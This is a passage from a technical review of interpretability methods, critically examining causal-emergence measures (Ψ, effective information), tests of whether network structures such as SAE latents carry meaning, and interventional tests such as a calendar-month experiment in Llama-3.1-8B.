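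For example, suppose a system draws three new random bits at every step, and the only rule is that their parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) never changes. Knowing one or two of the bits reveals nothing about the parity of all three, but that parity perfectly predicts the parity at the next step, so parity is emergent.

In this system, even the full present state does not help predict any single future bit. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because a collective property predicts only another collective property. If parity instead determines the first bit's next value and the other bits are coin flips, they call it downward causation.

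They also prove that a system has an emergent variable exactly when its parts have synergy about their joint future. Like synergy, emergence depends on the choice of parts. For example, parity is no longer emergent if it is itself counted as a part.

### The Ψ score and its errors

Unique information is hard to calculate in large systems, so Rosas and colleagues offer a simpler score:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ_k I(part k now; V later).

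For the three random bits, parity carries 1 bit of information about its own future and no single bit carries any information about that future, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. For three copies of one persisting bit, where V is that bit, each copy predicts V's future perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. V is not emergent because any one copy already provides it.

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence under any redundancy function that has a few basic properties. But a negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the subtracted sum counts shared information once for every part that has it. For example, if we combine the two triples into one six-part system and let V consist of the parity and the copied bit, then Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though V includes the emergent parity.

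Rosas and colleagues simulated collisions of two patterns, such as gliders, in the Game of Life on a grid of 225 cells. They used V to record which types of pattern were present, and compared its value at the start with its value 1,000 steps later. V's information about its own future was 0.99 and Ψ was 0.58, so the individual cells' information about V's future added up to only 0.41, even though that sum counts information shared between cells more than once.

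*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for some of the double counting. The simplest correction adds back the information that all n parts share, multiplied by n − 1. It raised Ψ for the centre of mass from −1.39 to 0.66 in a simulated flock of ten birds circling in tight formation, and it raised Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98 in schools of ten real fish.

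The correction requires a redundancy function, and Sas and colleagues used MMI, which can treat unrelated parts as redundant. This table compares the two scores, in bits:

| System | V | Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random bits whose parity persists | the parity | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies of a persisting bit | that bit | −2 | 0 |
| Both triples together | the parity and the copied bit | −1 | −1 |
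| Two unrelated persisting bits | both bits | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated, slowly varying signals | their sum | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The correction works for the three copies. It has no effect on the two triples together, because no information is common to all six parts. It also gives a positive score to two unrelated bits.

The last row shows a problem with Ψ itself. If each signal is Gaussian and has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, their sum has the same correlation with its next value, so it carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.81) = 1.20 bits about its future. Each signal carries only 0.37 bits about the future sum, because the other signal acts as noise. Ψ is therefore positive even though the signals never interact. The synergy again comes from adding the signals, but here it concerns the sum's next value.

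Real results may include some of this effect. When Sas and colleagues made simulated birds avoid each other so strongly that they no longer flew together, the uncorrected Ψ for the birds' centre of mass was still 0.335, compared with 0.63 for a flock that moved in a coordinated but flexible way. A useful control would combine the movements of birds taken from separate simulations, since those birds cannot have influenced each other. Subtracting the control's Ψ from the flock's would measure how much the flock adds.

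### Effective information

Hoel introduced his theory with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) illustrates it with colliding balls. The detailed description follows every ball, and the coarse one gives only the number of balls in each of several boxes. The theory is a way to determine at which level the present state has a stronger effect on the next one.

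The measure of strength is effective information (EI). As Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it, one puts the system into each of its n states equally often, records what state follows, and calculates the mutual information between the interventions and their effects:

EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state | present state).

Consider a system with four states, A to D, whose rows give the probabilities of the next state:

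| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the system starts in each of the four states with probability ¼, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for A, B or C and zero for D. EI is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.58 = 0.81 bits.

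The coarse description treats A, B and C as a single state, M. To intervene on M, one averages over interventions on A, B and C. M always leads to M, and D always leads to D, so the coarse description has an EI of 1 bit. The gain of 0.19 bits is the causal emergence. Hoel uses a version with eight states, in which EI rises from about 0.55 bits to 1 bit. As the number of interchangeable states grows, the EI of the detailed description approaches zero, while that of the coarse description stays at 1 bit.

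Hoel explains such gains with the formula EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy). Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successors. A coarse description has fewer states, which lowers log₂ n, but the term in brackets can rise enough to increase EI overall. Most neural networks are deterministic once the weights and input are fixed, so a coarse description of them could raise EI only by reducing degeneracy. In Hoel's example of six deterministic logic gates, grouping the gates in pairs raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

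Not every grouping raises EI. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives two groupings of the same small network, and only one raises it. Hoel's procedure searches all groupings for the highest EI, but eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and twenty in about 50 trillion. The theories also differ on whether parity is emergent. For the three random bits, EI is 1 bit in both the detailed and the coarse description, so parity is not emergent by Hoel's original measure.

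### Why the distribution of interventions matters

In the four-state example, state D receives a quarter of the interventions in the detailed description but half in the coarse one, and this difference accounts for the whole gain. If M receives three quarters of the interventions and D one quarter, as in the detailed description, the coarse description also carries only 0.81 bits. If the detailed system instead starts in D half the time and in A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description carries 1 bit.

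Rosas and colleagues note that a coarse variable can never carry more information about its own future than the full state carries about the system's future, if both amounts are calculated from the same distribution of states. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Effective information (EI) avoids the limit by using a new uniform distribution at each level. Rosas and colleagues object that this gives weight to transitions the system may never make, and that a real system's transition probabilities are rarely known exactly.

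One of Hoel's two replies is that a causal measure should not use the distribution of states that happens to occur. If a gate copies its own state and is always at 1, observing it can't show what would happen at 0, so one has to set it to both values, as in a randomised experiment. This is a good reason to intervene, but it doesn't determine how often to set each state. That choice is especially difficult for a neural network's activations, which are continuous and have no natural limits. To use a uniform distribution, one has to choose a range and a set of coordinates, and most of the resulting activations might be unlike any that real inputs produce.

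The other reply compares a system to a communication channel. Claude Shannon showed that a channel has a maximum capacity, which a sender can reach only by choosing the right code. In the example, the capacity is 1 bit. Uniform interventions on the four states use 0.81 bits of it, and uniform interventions on M and D use all of it. The coarse description therefore identifies a useful way of controlling the system. But the capacity belongs to the detailed system, so the comparison does not show that the coarse level has any influence the detailed level lacks.

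Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, accept that total mutual information cannot rise at a coarser level, but argue that its type can change. They show small networks in which grouping makes redundant information synergistic. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that effective information (EI) is the only correct measure of causation.

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), partly because critics had objected to the uniform distribution. The new version starts from sufficiency, which is how likely a cause is to produce its effect, and necessity, which is how unlikely the effect is without that cause. Hoel argues that both underlie most existing measures of causation. The old theory picked a single best level, but the new one follows a series of descriptions from fine to coarse and measures the gain each one adds. It still weights all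 states equally at each level, so changing the level still changes the distribution of interventions.

One version of the new score is determinism minus degeneracy, without the factor log₂ n, which makes emergence easier to achieve. If a system has one bit that persists and another that is random at every step, the full system scores 0.5 and a description that ignores the random bit scores 1, so dropping an irrelevant part counts as emergence. EI is 1 bit in both cases, so EI shows no emergence. Under the definition used by Rosas and colleagues, the persisting bit cannot be emergent because it is a single part.

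Averaging over detailed states causes a separate problem. Suppose M contained two states, one that always leads to D and one that never does. In the coarse description, M would lead to D half the time, which is true of neither state, and the effect of "setting M" would depend on how one set it. Hoel's revised theory discards coarse descriptions whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed ones. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) proposes a related condition with two parts, neither of which a high EI guarantees by itself. The coarse dynamics must reproduce what happens at the coarse level, and a coarse state must be able to stand in for the detailed states it summarises.

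### Evidence from networks that learn to predict

Researchers have tested Ψ mainly on reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only how the network reads out its state. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024), Tolle, Luppi and colleagues used reservoirs of 100 neurons to forecast six chaotic systems. They took the forecast as V and the neurons as the parts.

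An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the reservoirs' settings over 3,000 generations. Selecting for accurate forecasts raised Ψ, and selecting for high Ψ made the forecasts more accurate. Among 4,000 reservoirs with random settings, forecasts with a positive Ψ had a median success rate above 0.8 for each of the six chaotic systems. In four of them, most of the successful forecasts also had a positive Ψ.

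Part of the link between accuracy and Ψ may follow from the definition of Ψ. The chaotic systems change only a little from one step to the next, so the current value of an accurate forecast predicts its next value well, which raises the first term of Ψ. Shuffling the trained readout weights lowered both accuracy and Ψ, which Tolle and colleagues take as evidence that the emergent information is relevant to the task. But the shuffled readouts also produced different forecasts, so this test does not separate synergy from predictability. Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden variable might have affected both accuracy and Ψ.

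Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a large-scale variable, V, that the network learns. A fixed reservoir of 500 neurons feeds a narrow trained layer called the bottleneck, and the network uses the bottleneck's activity to predict the next input. V consists of the three directions in which that activity varies most. They trained the network on three chaotic systems, viewed from many angles, and tested it on three systems not used in training. Without the bottleneck, the network fitted the training data but failed to generalise.

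During training, the prediction error fell steadily, but Ψ fell and then rose to its maximum. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the fall as memorisation and the rise as generalisation, and link the turning point to grokking. Networks trained on harder tasks reached a higher Ψ relative to its starting value.

They found a similar curve in recordings from eight rats that learned a maze over eight sessions. For each session, they trained a small network to predict a rat's position and velocity from the firing of neurons in the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex, then calculated Ψ for the network's bottleneck. Ψ fell and then rose, and it reached its estimated minimum before the prediction error did. The network extracts the bottleneck variable from the recordings, but the brain is not known to use it. Ψ subtracts a term for each recorded neuron, so it could change if the number of neurons varied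 between sessions.

Their follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), weakens the original interpretation. They trained the same kind of network on correct targets, on targets in scrambled order and on targets from a different sequence. With correct targets, Ψ reached its minimum by about the tenth pass through the training data (epoch 10). It also fell early in both control groups, so the fall does not depend on learning the task. Ψ rose again later only in the networks with correct targets. In those networks, the error on new views and on unseen systems fell from the start, so there was no initial phase in which they only memorised.

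Ψ remained negative throughout the follow-up, even after a correction for information that pairs of neurons share, so it never met the condition that would establish emergence. Rajpal and Goodman therefore interpret only its changes. Over training, Ψ rose about 115 nats (166 bits) more with correct targets than in the controls. With 500 neurons, a fall of 0.23 nats in the average neuron's information about V's future could produce this difference. The rise may therefore mean mostly that individual neurons became less informative about V, or shared less information, rather than that V became a much better predictor of its own future.

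### What is causal about causal emergence

Ψ measures prediction. Rosas and colleagues use "causal" in the economist Clive Granger's sense, where one variable causes another if its past helps predict the other's future. In passively observed data, a common cause can make one variable predict another even if neither affects the other. Rosas and colleagues note that one could also calculate Ψ from interventions, which would change its meaning.

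In the bottleneck networks, V predicts its own future without causing it. The bottleneck receives signals from the reservoir but sends none back, so overwriting the bottleneck's activity at one step would change the prediction at that step but not the bottleneck's next state. V is predictive because the reservoir and the input shape both its present and future values. In Tolle and colleagues' networks, by contrast, each forecast becomes the next input during testing, so changing one forecast changes later ones.

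Hoel's measure is defined in terms of interventions, but these are interventions on a model of the system. To use it to claim that a variable inside a network has causal power, researchers would have to change the network's activations and measure the effects. They would also have to state the distribution of changes and how they set each large-scale value.

### What counts as time in a transformer

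Both theories compare a system's state at one time with its state at a later time. This is straightforward for a reservoir, which applies the same rule at every step, but a transformer has three possible definitions of a time step.

If layers are treated as time steps, the current state is the residual stream after one layer and the later state is the residual stream after a later layer. The system must include the vectors at all positions, because attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has its own weights, so no single set of transition probabilities covers every layer, and a value of Ψ applies only to the chosen pair of layers. A variable may also predict its own later value simply because the residual stream carries it forward.

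If time runs from token to token, a head's activity can again predict its own next value without causing it. A head's output at one token can affect higher layers at the next token, but it cannot directly affect the same head there, because that head reads the stream from below its own layer. While the model generates text, the head can affect its own later activity only through the token that the model chooses. While the model reads a fixed text, the head cannot affect its own later activity at all, so any information that its activity carries about its next value must come from common causes, such as a text that stays on one topic. This applies to the ΦID studies of attention heads too, since they compare the same heads at successive tokens.

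If time is measured over training, the state is the network's weights and the rule is the training algorithm. A single training run gives one trajectory, so estimating mutual information between early and late states would take many runs. In the bottleneck studies, "now" and "later" in the formula for Ψ are instead neighbouring steps of the input, although the graphs show Ψ at successive epochs.

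## Whether a structure corresponds to a meaning

A structure in a network is semantically relevant when it varies systematically with a meaning or task variable that someone has defined independently of that structure. None of the measures described so far requires this. For example, the parity of three random bits can predict its own future perfectly, even though it doesn't mean anything. Quanshi Zhang's group calls large Harsanyi interactions "symbolic concepts", but a set of words can have a large interaction even when no one has said what the concept is.

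Researchers often assign a meaning to a structure after finding it, as when they label an SAE latent by the texts that activate it most. Suppose those texts contain "not good", "not great" and "not very nice". The label "negated praise" fits all three, but so do "negated adjective", "mild complaint" and "phrase that begins with 'not'". These texts can't confirm the label, because researchers used them to choose it.

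### Testing a meaning stated in advance

A proper test has four steps:

1. Name the variable, and say how to determine its value without looking at the network. For negated praise, people could label a list of phrases before anyone records an activation.
2. Predict how the structure will vary, including where it should not vary. The latent should be active on "hardly brilliant", which does not contain "not", and inactive on "not blue".
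3. Compare the result with controls. Besides shuffled labels and an untrained network, these should include phrases of the same length and frequency.
4. Test the prediction on unseen cases, preferably with new words.

The last step, retesting on fresh phrases, matters most when the researcher found the structure by searching through many candidates. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and none is related to negated praise, about 16 will still separate two sets of phrases by chance at a significance level of 0.001. The chance that any of those 16 passes again on a fresh set of phrases is below 2%.

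### Idioms and the embedding of a phrase

Idioms provide a variable defined independently of any network. The meaning of "fill the bucket" is compositional, which means that it follows from the words and how they are combined, but the meaning of "kick the bucket" can't be worked out from its words alone. The prediction is that a phrase's representation should be closer to a combination of its words' representations if the phrase is compositional than if it is an idiom. *On the Compositionality Prediction of Noun Phrases using Poincaré Embeddings* (2019) traces this prediction to work by Choueka in 1988.

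Jansma, in *A Compositional Calculus for Semantic Synergy in Language Model Embeddings*, tests a version of this prediction. An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent a whole text. Jansma defines a phrase's "semantic synergy" as its embedding minus the contribution of every shorter run of adjacent words in the phrase. Despite the name, this does not involve mutual information.

The calculation uses Möbius inversion, which Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, presents as a general way of getting from a whole to the contributions of its parts. Harsanyi interactions are one case of it: the contributions of all the parts, counting the whole itself as a part, add up to the value of the whole. For a phrase of three words, a, b and c, the parts are a, b, c, ab, bc and abc. If E is the embedding and s the contribution, then:

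- s(a) = E(a), s(b) = E(b) and s(c) = E(c)
- s(ab) = E(ab) − E(a) − E(b)
- s(bc) = E(bc) − E(b) − E(c)
- s(abc) = E(abc) − s(ab) − s(bc) − s(a) − s(b) − s(c)

Substituting the first three lines into the last cancels E(a) and E(c) and leaves

s(abc) = E(abc) − E(ab) − E(bc) + E(b).

For "kick the bucket", the semantic synergy is E(kick the bucket) − E(kick the) − E(the bucket) + E(the). This is the interaction contrast again, and its two factors are whether "kick" comes before "the" and whether "bucket" comes after it. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is high for texts about death, and its values for these four texts are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The semantic synergy in that coordinate is 0.7. If the corresponding values for "fill the bucket" are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, its synergy is zero.

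For a longer phrase, the measure takes the whole phrase, subtracts the phrase without its last word and the phrase without its first word, and adds back the phrase without either. It therefore captures only the joint effect of the first and last words. In "kick the bucket soon", the idiom appears in both the whole phrase and the phrase without "soon", so its contribution largely cancels. The researcher therefore has to know where the idiom begins and ends. The formula also depends on what counts as a part. If every subset of the words counted, as it does for Harsanyi interactions, the formula for "kick the bucket" would have eight terms, including one for "kick bucket". Jansma treats such alternatives as equally valid theories of the same system.

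Jansma applied the measure to 107 pairs of short English phrases, idiomatic and literal, in two embedding models. Idioms scored higher in both, with a Cohen's d (Hedges' g without the correction for small samples) of about 1.8. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a randomly chosen idiom scores higher than a randomly chosen literal phrase about 90% of the time. The measure separated the phrases better than other residuals did, and in a supporting experiment it picked out proper names whose meaning does not follow from their words.

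Jansma also computed the measure for each layer of two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Pythia-1B. The non-compositional structure appeared mainly in the middle-to-late layers and became strong only late in training. This late growth suggests that normalisation, which produces interaction even without training, does not fully explain the result.

Familiarity is harder to exclude. Idioms and proper names appear word for word many times in training data, and a model might represent any such fixed expression as a unit, whatever it means. Comparing them with common literal expressions, such as "wash your hands", would separate the two explanations. If the literal expressions also have high semantic synergy, the measure responds to fixed wording.

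A large residual also does not show that the embedding contains the right meaning. The embedding of "kick the bucket" can be far from where its parts would put it and still be nowhere near "die". In *IdioLink* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to find expressions with the same meaning, even the best embedding models often failed when the wording differed, and relied heavily on shared words and similar topics. Jansma has some evidence of a connection to meaning, since directions derived from the measure moved phrase embeddings toward their idiomatic interpretations. In *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with epsilon-compositionality*, Wold, Simon and colleagues argue more generally that it is unclear how earlier tests on idioms relate to the formal definitions of compositionality in semantics, and they base their own measure on those definitions.

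### Multiplying latents

Because an ordinary SAE only adds up directions, it has two ways to represent a compound such as "Starbucks". It can devote a separate latent to the company, or it can activate one latent for stars and one for coffee, which is also what it might do for a text about drinking coffee under the stars. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add a way to represent the combination. Their decoder includes products of latents:

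x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i and aᵢ is its direction. The vector bᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active, and cᵢⱼₖ only when i, j and k all are. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE instead builds all the pair vectors from a small set of shared directions, typically 64. For GPT-2 Small, this adds only 3% more parameters.

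Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. They tested how well a single latent could predict labels that other people had assigned, such as the topic of a news article or the language of a text. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 8 percentage points higher for PolySAE. The gain ranged from less than 1 point in one version for Gemma-2-2B to about 12 points in GPT-2 Small. This is a fair test of semantic relevance because the labels existed beforehand, but it covers only single latents and doesn't test whether the products mean anything.

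The products did not make the reconstruction more accurate either. PolySAE had a lower error than the ordinary SAE in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, and a slightly higher error in 7. These results are no evidence that the products capture variation in the activations that sums of latents miss. PolySAE seems to divide up the same variation differently, in a way that happens to match people's labels better.

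To distinguish composition from co-occurrence, Koromilas and colleagues measured the interaction strength of each pair of latents from the decoder's weights. They also counted how often both latents were active on the same token in a million texts. Interaction strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents.

The comparison rules out one uninteresting explanation, but it doesn't support composition in particular. Covariance is calculated from the same kind of data as co-occurrence, and for rarely active latents it depends largely on how often both are active, so its high correlation with co-occurrence is unsurprising. Random interaction strengths would also have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence. A more direct test would check whether the strengths predict a list of compounds drawn up in advance.

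The best-known example pairs a latent for "star" with one for "coffee" and "tea", in a text that mentions espresso just before the word "Starbucks". Koromilas and colleagues say they selected such examples. They describe the star latent as standing for fame, but it could be active simply because the word begins with "Star". The company took its name from a character in *Moby-Dick*, so the meaning of "Starbucks" isn't composed of stars and coffee the way the meaning of "coffee cup" is composed of coffee and cups.

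To look beyond selected cases, they also had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rate 70,000 pairs of latents on how well each pair's interaction matched the concept that the two latents together would suggest. Of these, 8,550, or 12%, scored above 0.9. This figure needs a baseline, such as the ratings for the same texts with randomly chosen pairs of latents. If 10% of those pairs also scored above 0.9, hardly any of the 8,550 would count as evidence.

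A final experiment tested whether GPT-2 Small could be steered toward 27 compound concepts, using 12 prompts for each. For example, steering with the latents for "canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial pipeline led to "Keystone XL". The target word moved up in the model's ranking in 230 of the 324 cases and down in only 3, and PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the added vector was aᵢ + aⱼ, the sum of the two latents' own directions, without the interaction vector bᵢⱼ. The experiment is therefore evidence that PolySAE learns useful directions for single latents. Testing the products would require adding bᵢⱼ as well and checking whether steering improves.

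### Designs that vary two meanings at once

A 2×2 design presents every combination of two variables specified in advance, as the interaction contrast requires. Claflin (2026) used this design in *Feature Integration Spaces* to study what SAEs leave out. He argues that networks encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. In his example, "surprise" suggests joy when paired with "birthday" and anxiety when paired with "diagnosis".

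Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from weighted sums and products of its latents. He trained another SAE on the second model's internal vector, which gave 7,500 "integration features". The weighted sums made up 95.5% of the second model's correction and the products 4.5%, although the name "integration features" suggests non-additive combination. Claflin thinks a much larger SAE could learn some of these combinations.

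The texts in Claflin's experiment were formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. Among the 7,500 integration features, number 4022 differed most between the four conditions (p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). Multiplying that value by 7,500 to allow for the search still gives only about 0.00002, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The measured difference is probably too large, though, because Claflin chose the feature for its response to the same texts. A feature that tracked only formality could also differ strongly between the conditions.

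For a more specific test, he set the feature to several values and measured how the model's scores changed for words in four categories, which the language model Gemini had supplied:

| | Low emotion | High emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | perhaps, therefore, consequently | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary |
| Casual | yeah, basically, whatever | totally, literally, absolutely |

The feature's effect on emotional words depended on whether the words were formal (p = 0.027). Setting the weighted sums in the same way produced no such interaction, and neither did setting a control feature that had not responded to the four conditions. These controls are a good test of whether just any intervention would produce the result.

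These results do not settle what the feature corresponds to. The interaction came from the casual, emotional words, whose scores moved in the opposite direction from the others. But "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" are all intensifiers, and "literally" is hardly emotional. A feature that affects intensifiers, with no connection to emotion, could give the same result. With so few words in each cell, a peculiarity of one set can look like an interaction between two meanings. Testing a new list of words, rated by people for formality and emotion and balanced for parts of speech, would supply the missing fourth step.

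### Probes that do the work themselves

Many claims about meaning rest on probes, and a flexible probe can compute a variable the network never computed. Suppose an activation contains two independent bits in separate coordinates. A linear probe cannot predict their exclusive-or, but a probe that multiplies the coordinates can. Its success shows that the activation contains both bits, but the probe may be the only place where they are combined. *Compositionality & Semantic Probes*, a set of online notes, makes the same point about the meaning of phrases. If an additive probe works, the representation may already encode the parts so that they combine almost linearly. If only a nonlinear probe works, the probe may be doing more of the combining itself.

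Researchers can use a control task to check whether a probe is memorising words. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe to predict it. No network has learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it reaches 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task, most of its success may come from memorisation. Drawing a new label for every occurrence would make the control easier to pass, because words would have no fixed labels to memorise and even a very flexible probe would stay near chance on new examples.

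Testing the probe on words it never saw in training rules out memorised word labels. The exclusive-or probe would still pass, because it has learned a rule that applies to new cases. A claim that the network itself represents a combination therefore has to specify the form of the probe.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked whether two neurons in an image network are more interpretable together than individually. They scored a neuron's interpretability by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. They defined a pair's "synergy" as the score of the two neurons' summed activity minus the higher of their individual scores. Most pairs had negative synergy, but some sums were clearly more interpretable than either neuron alone.

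This score measures how similar a few extreme examples are, without requiring anyone to name a meaning. In another experiment from the same study, an automated judge was given images that activated a neuron and had to pick which of two new images would also activate it. Its accuracy fell as the images came from closer to the middle of the neuron's activation range. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore describe only a small part of what a neuron or latent does. Sampling texts from the whole range of a latent's activity, including texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive, gives a better estimate of how well the label fits.

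### Interpretable structure without training

Klindt and colleagues found that, in trained networks, directions identified by grouping similar activations were more interpretable than single neurons. They found this in networks with random weights too, and they note that Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported similar evidence earlier in 2023.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar inputs. Two mostly blue images remain close together after passing through random weights, so a method that looks for groups will find a "blue" group. In a language model, every occurrence of "coffee" enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE may find a coffee latent before the model has learned anything about coffee. In the trained image network that Klindt and colleagues studied, groups had the largest advantage over single neurons when they judged similarity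 by colour, and a smaller advantage when they judged it by category.

Such a latent is semantically relevant by the definition given here, because it varies with the presence of coffee. But it reflects the input and doesn't show what training added. A harder test uses variables that surface features don't reveal. For example, a latent for negated praise should respond similarly to "not good" and "hardly brilliant", which share no words, and should do so more reliably in the trained network than in the untrained one.

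### Unrelated premises with more synergy than related ones

If synergy measured how meanings combine, it should be higher for texts that belong together than for texts that don't. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) tests this with 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises. The researchers used Llama 3.2-3B to calculate the log probability of each claim after no premise, after each premise alone and after both. They treated the rise in log probability as the information that the premises carry about the claim, and used the MMI redundancy function to split it into PID terms. As a null model, they paired each claim with premises from other essays.

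The averages below are in bits per token. The first three values for unrelated premises follow from the PID terms that Goodall and colleagues report.

| | Real premises | Unrelated premises |
|---|---|---|
| First premise alone | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Second premise alone | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| Both premises | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| Redundancy | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Synergy | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Unrelated premises had more synergy than real ones, although together they said far less about the claim. The arithmetic explains why. Synergy equals the joint information minus the two single values plus the redundancy. A single unrelated premise made the claim slightly less probable on average, and subtracting a negative number adds to the total: 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.51. (Goodall and colleagues evidently count negative redundancy as zero for each claim, so its average can be positive even when both single values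 are negative on average.)

Goodall and colleagues object to interpreting the result as weaker semantic synergy between real premises. Each real premise gives the model a lot of information about the claim, and the MMI function counts most of it as redundant or unique. With unrelated premises, those two terms drop sharply, and any general effect of putting two texts before a third is counted as synergy. This defence is sound, but it means a higher synergy value does not indicate a stronger combination of meanings, and a positive value alone does not show that meanings combine at all. Redundancy and the single-premise values differed between real and unrelated premises in the expected direction.

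The sign of the synergy also depended on how a premise was removed. Goodall and colleagues deleted it from the text. When they instead left it in place and blocked the model's attention to it, the average synergy for real premises changed from 0.32 to −0.09, because the hidden text still shifted the position of the claim. They acknowledge that their measures formally measure reduction in uncertainty. "Semantic" in their names refers to the language model that supplies the probabilities.

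## Whether the model uses the structure

A structure inside a network is causally efficacious when changing it, and nothing else, changes what the model does. A probe can't establish this. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do it, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. They favour the interventionist account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed.

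### Necessity, sufficiency and control

Researchers use three kinds of intervention to test whether a model uses a structure. In a necessity test, they remove the structure and check whether the behaviour fails. In a sufficiency test, they keep the structure, replace everything else at that point in the network with uninformative values, and check whether the behaviour survives. In a control test, they give the structure the value it would have for a different input and check whether the output changes as predicted.

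| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on the structure, given this method of removal. | What the structure contributes, and whether the removal damaged something else. |
| Sufficiency | Later layers can produce the behaviour without the rest of the activation. | Whether they rely on the structure when the rest is present. |
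| Control | Later layers respond to the structure's value in the predicted way. | Whether the edit works by the same route as the intact model. |

A head can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. If two heads both copy the same name to the end of a sentence, either may be sufficient on its own, in which case neither is necessary. A head can also be necessary without being sufficient, as each head is for the toy neuron that fires only when two heads both write 1.

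A control test is the hardest of the three to pass by accident, because damage to a network can easily make its answers wrong but is unlikely to shift every answer by exactly two months.

### The calendar-month problem

Arora and colleagues applied all three tests to a problem about months. In a typical prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and the model has to complete a second date range of the same length that starts on May 13. The correct next word is "July". If the months are numbered from 0 to 11 and the three in the prompt are called A, B and C, the model has to infer the interval γ = B − A and add it to C to get the answer, D = C + γ, counting past December back to January.

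The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Arora and colleagues varied the three months independently and repeated this with ten combinations of name, noun and day of the month. The model ranked the correct month first in 62% of prompts and in the top three in 85%. Three months picked at random would include the correct one 25% of the time.

At each layer, they split the last token's activation into the terms of the functional ANOVA. The interval can appear only in the AB term or higher. For a fixed B, the interval takes each of its twelve values once as A runs through the months, so averaging over A removes it. By the same reasoning, the answer D can appear only in the three-way term, ABC.

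### Measuring how orderly a term is

The AB term has a separate vector for each pair of months. If it encodes only the interval, January–March and April–June should have the same vector. Arora and colleagues used a Fourier transform to measure how close the term comes to this. The transform splits the term into waves, each with k_A cycles over the values of A and k_B cycles over the values of B. A term that depends only on B − A contains only waves where k_A + k_B is 0 or another multiple of 12. The mode fraction is the share of the term's squared length in those waves.

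The mode fraction provably also has a simpler form. One averages the vectors of all pairs with the same interval, then divides the mean squared length of these averages by the mean squared length of the original vectors. The fraction is 1 if the interval completely determines the vector.

For a random term, the expected mode fraction is 0.09. An interaction term averages to zero over each factor, so neither k_A nor k_B can be zero. That leaves 11 × 11 = 121 possible waves, of which 11 meet the condition. For the three-way term, 11 of 1,331 waves meet the corresponding condition, which gives 0.008.

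Because a term can be very orderly but tiny, Arora and colleagues also calculated each term's energy fraction, its share of the activation's total variation. The AB term's share peaked at layer 15. Around layers 17–18, it began to fall, while the three-way term grew sharply and became organised by D.

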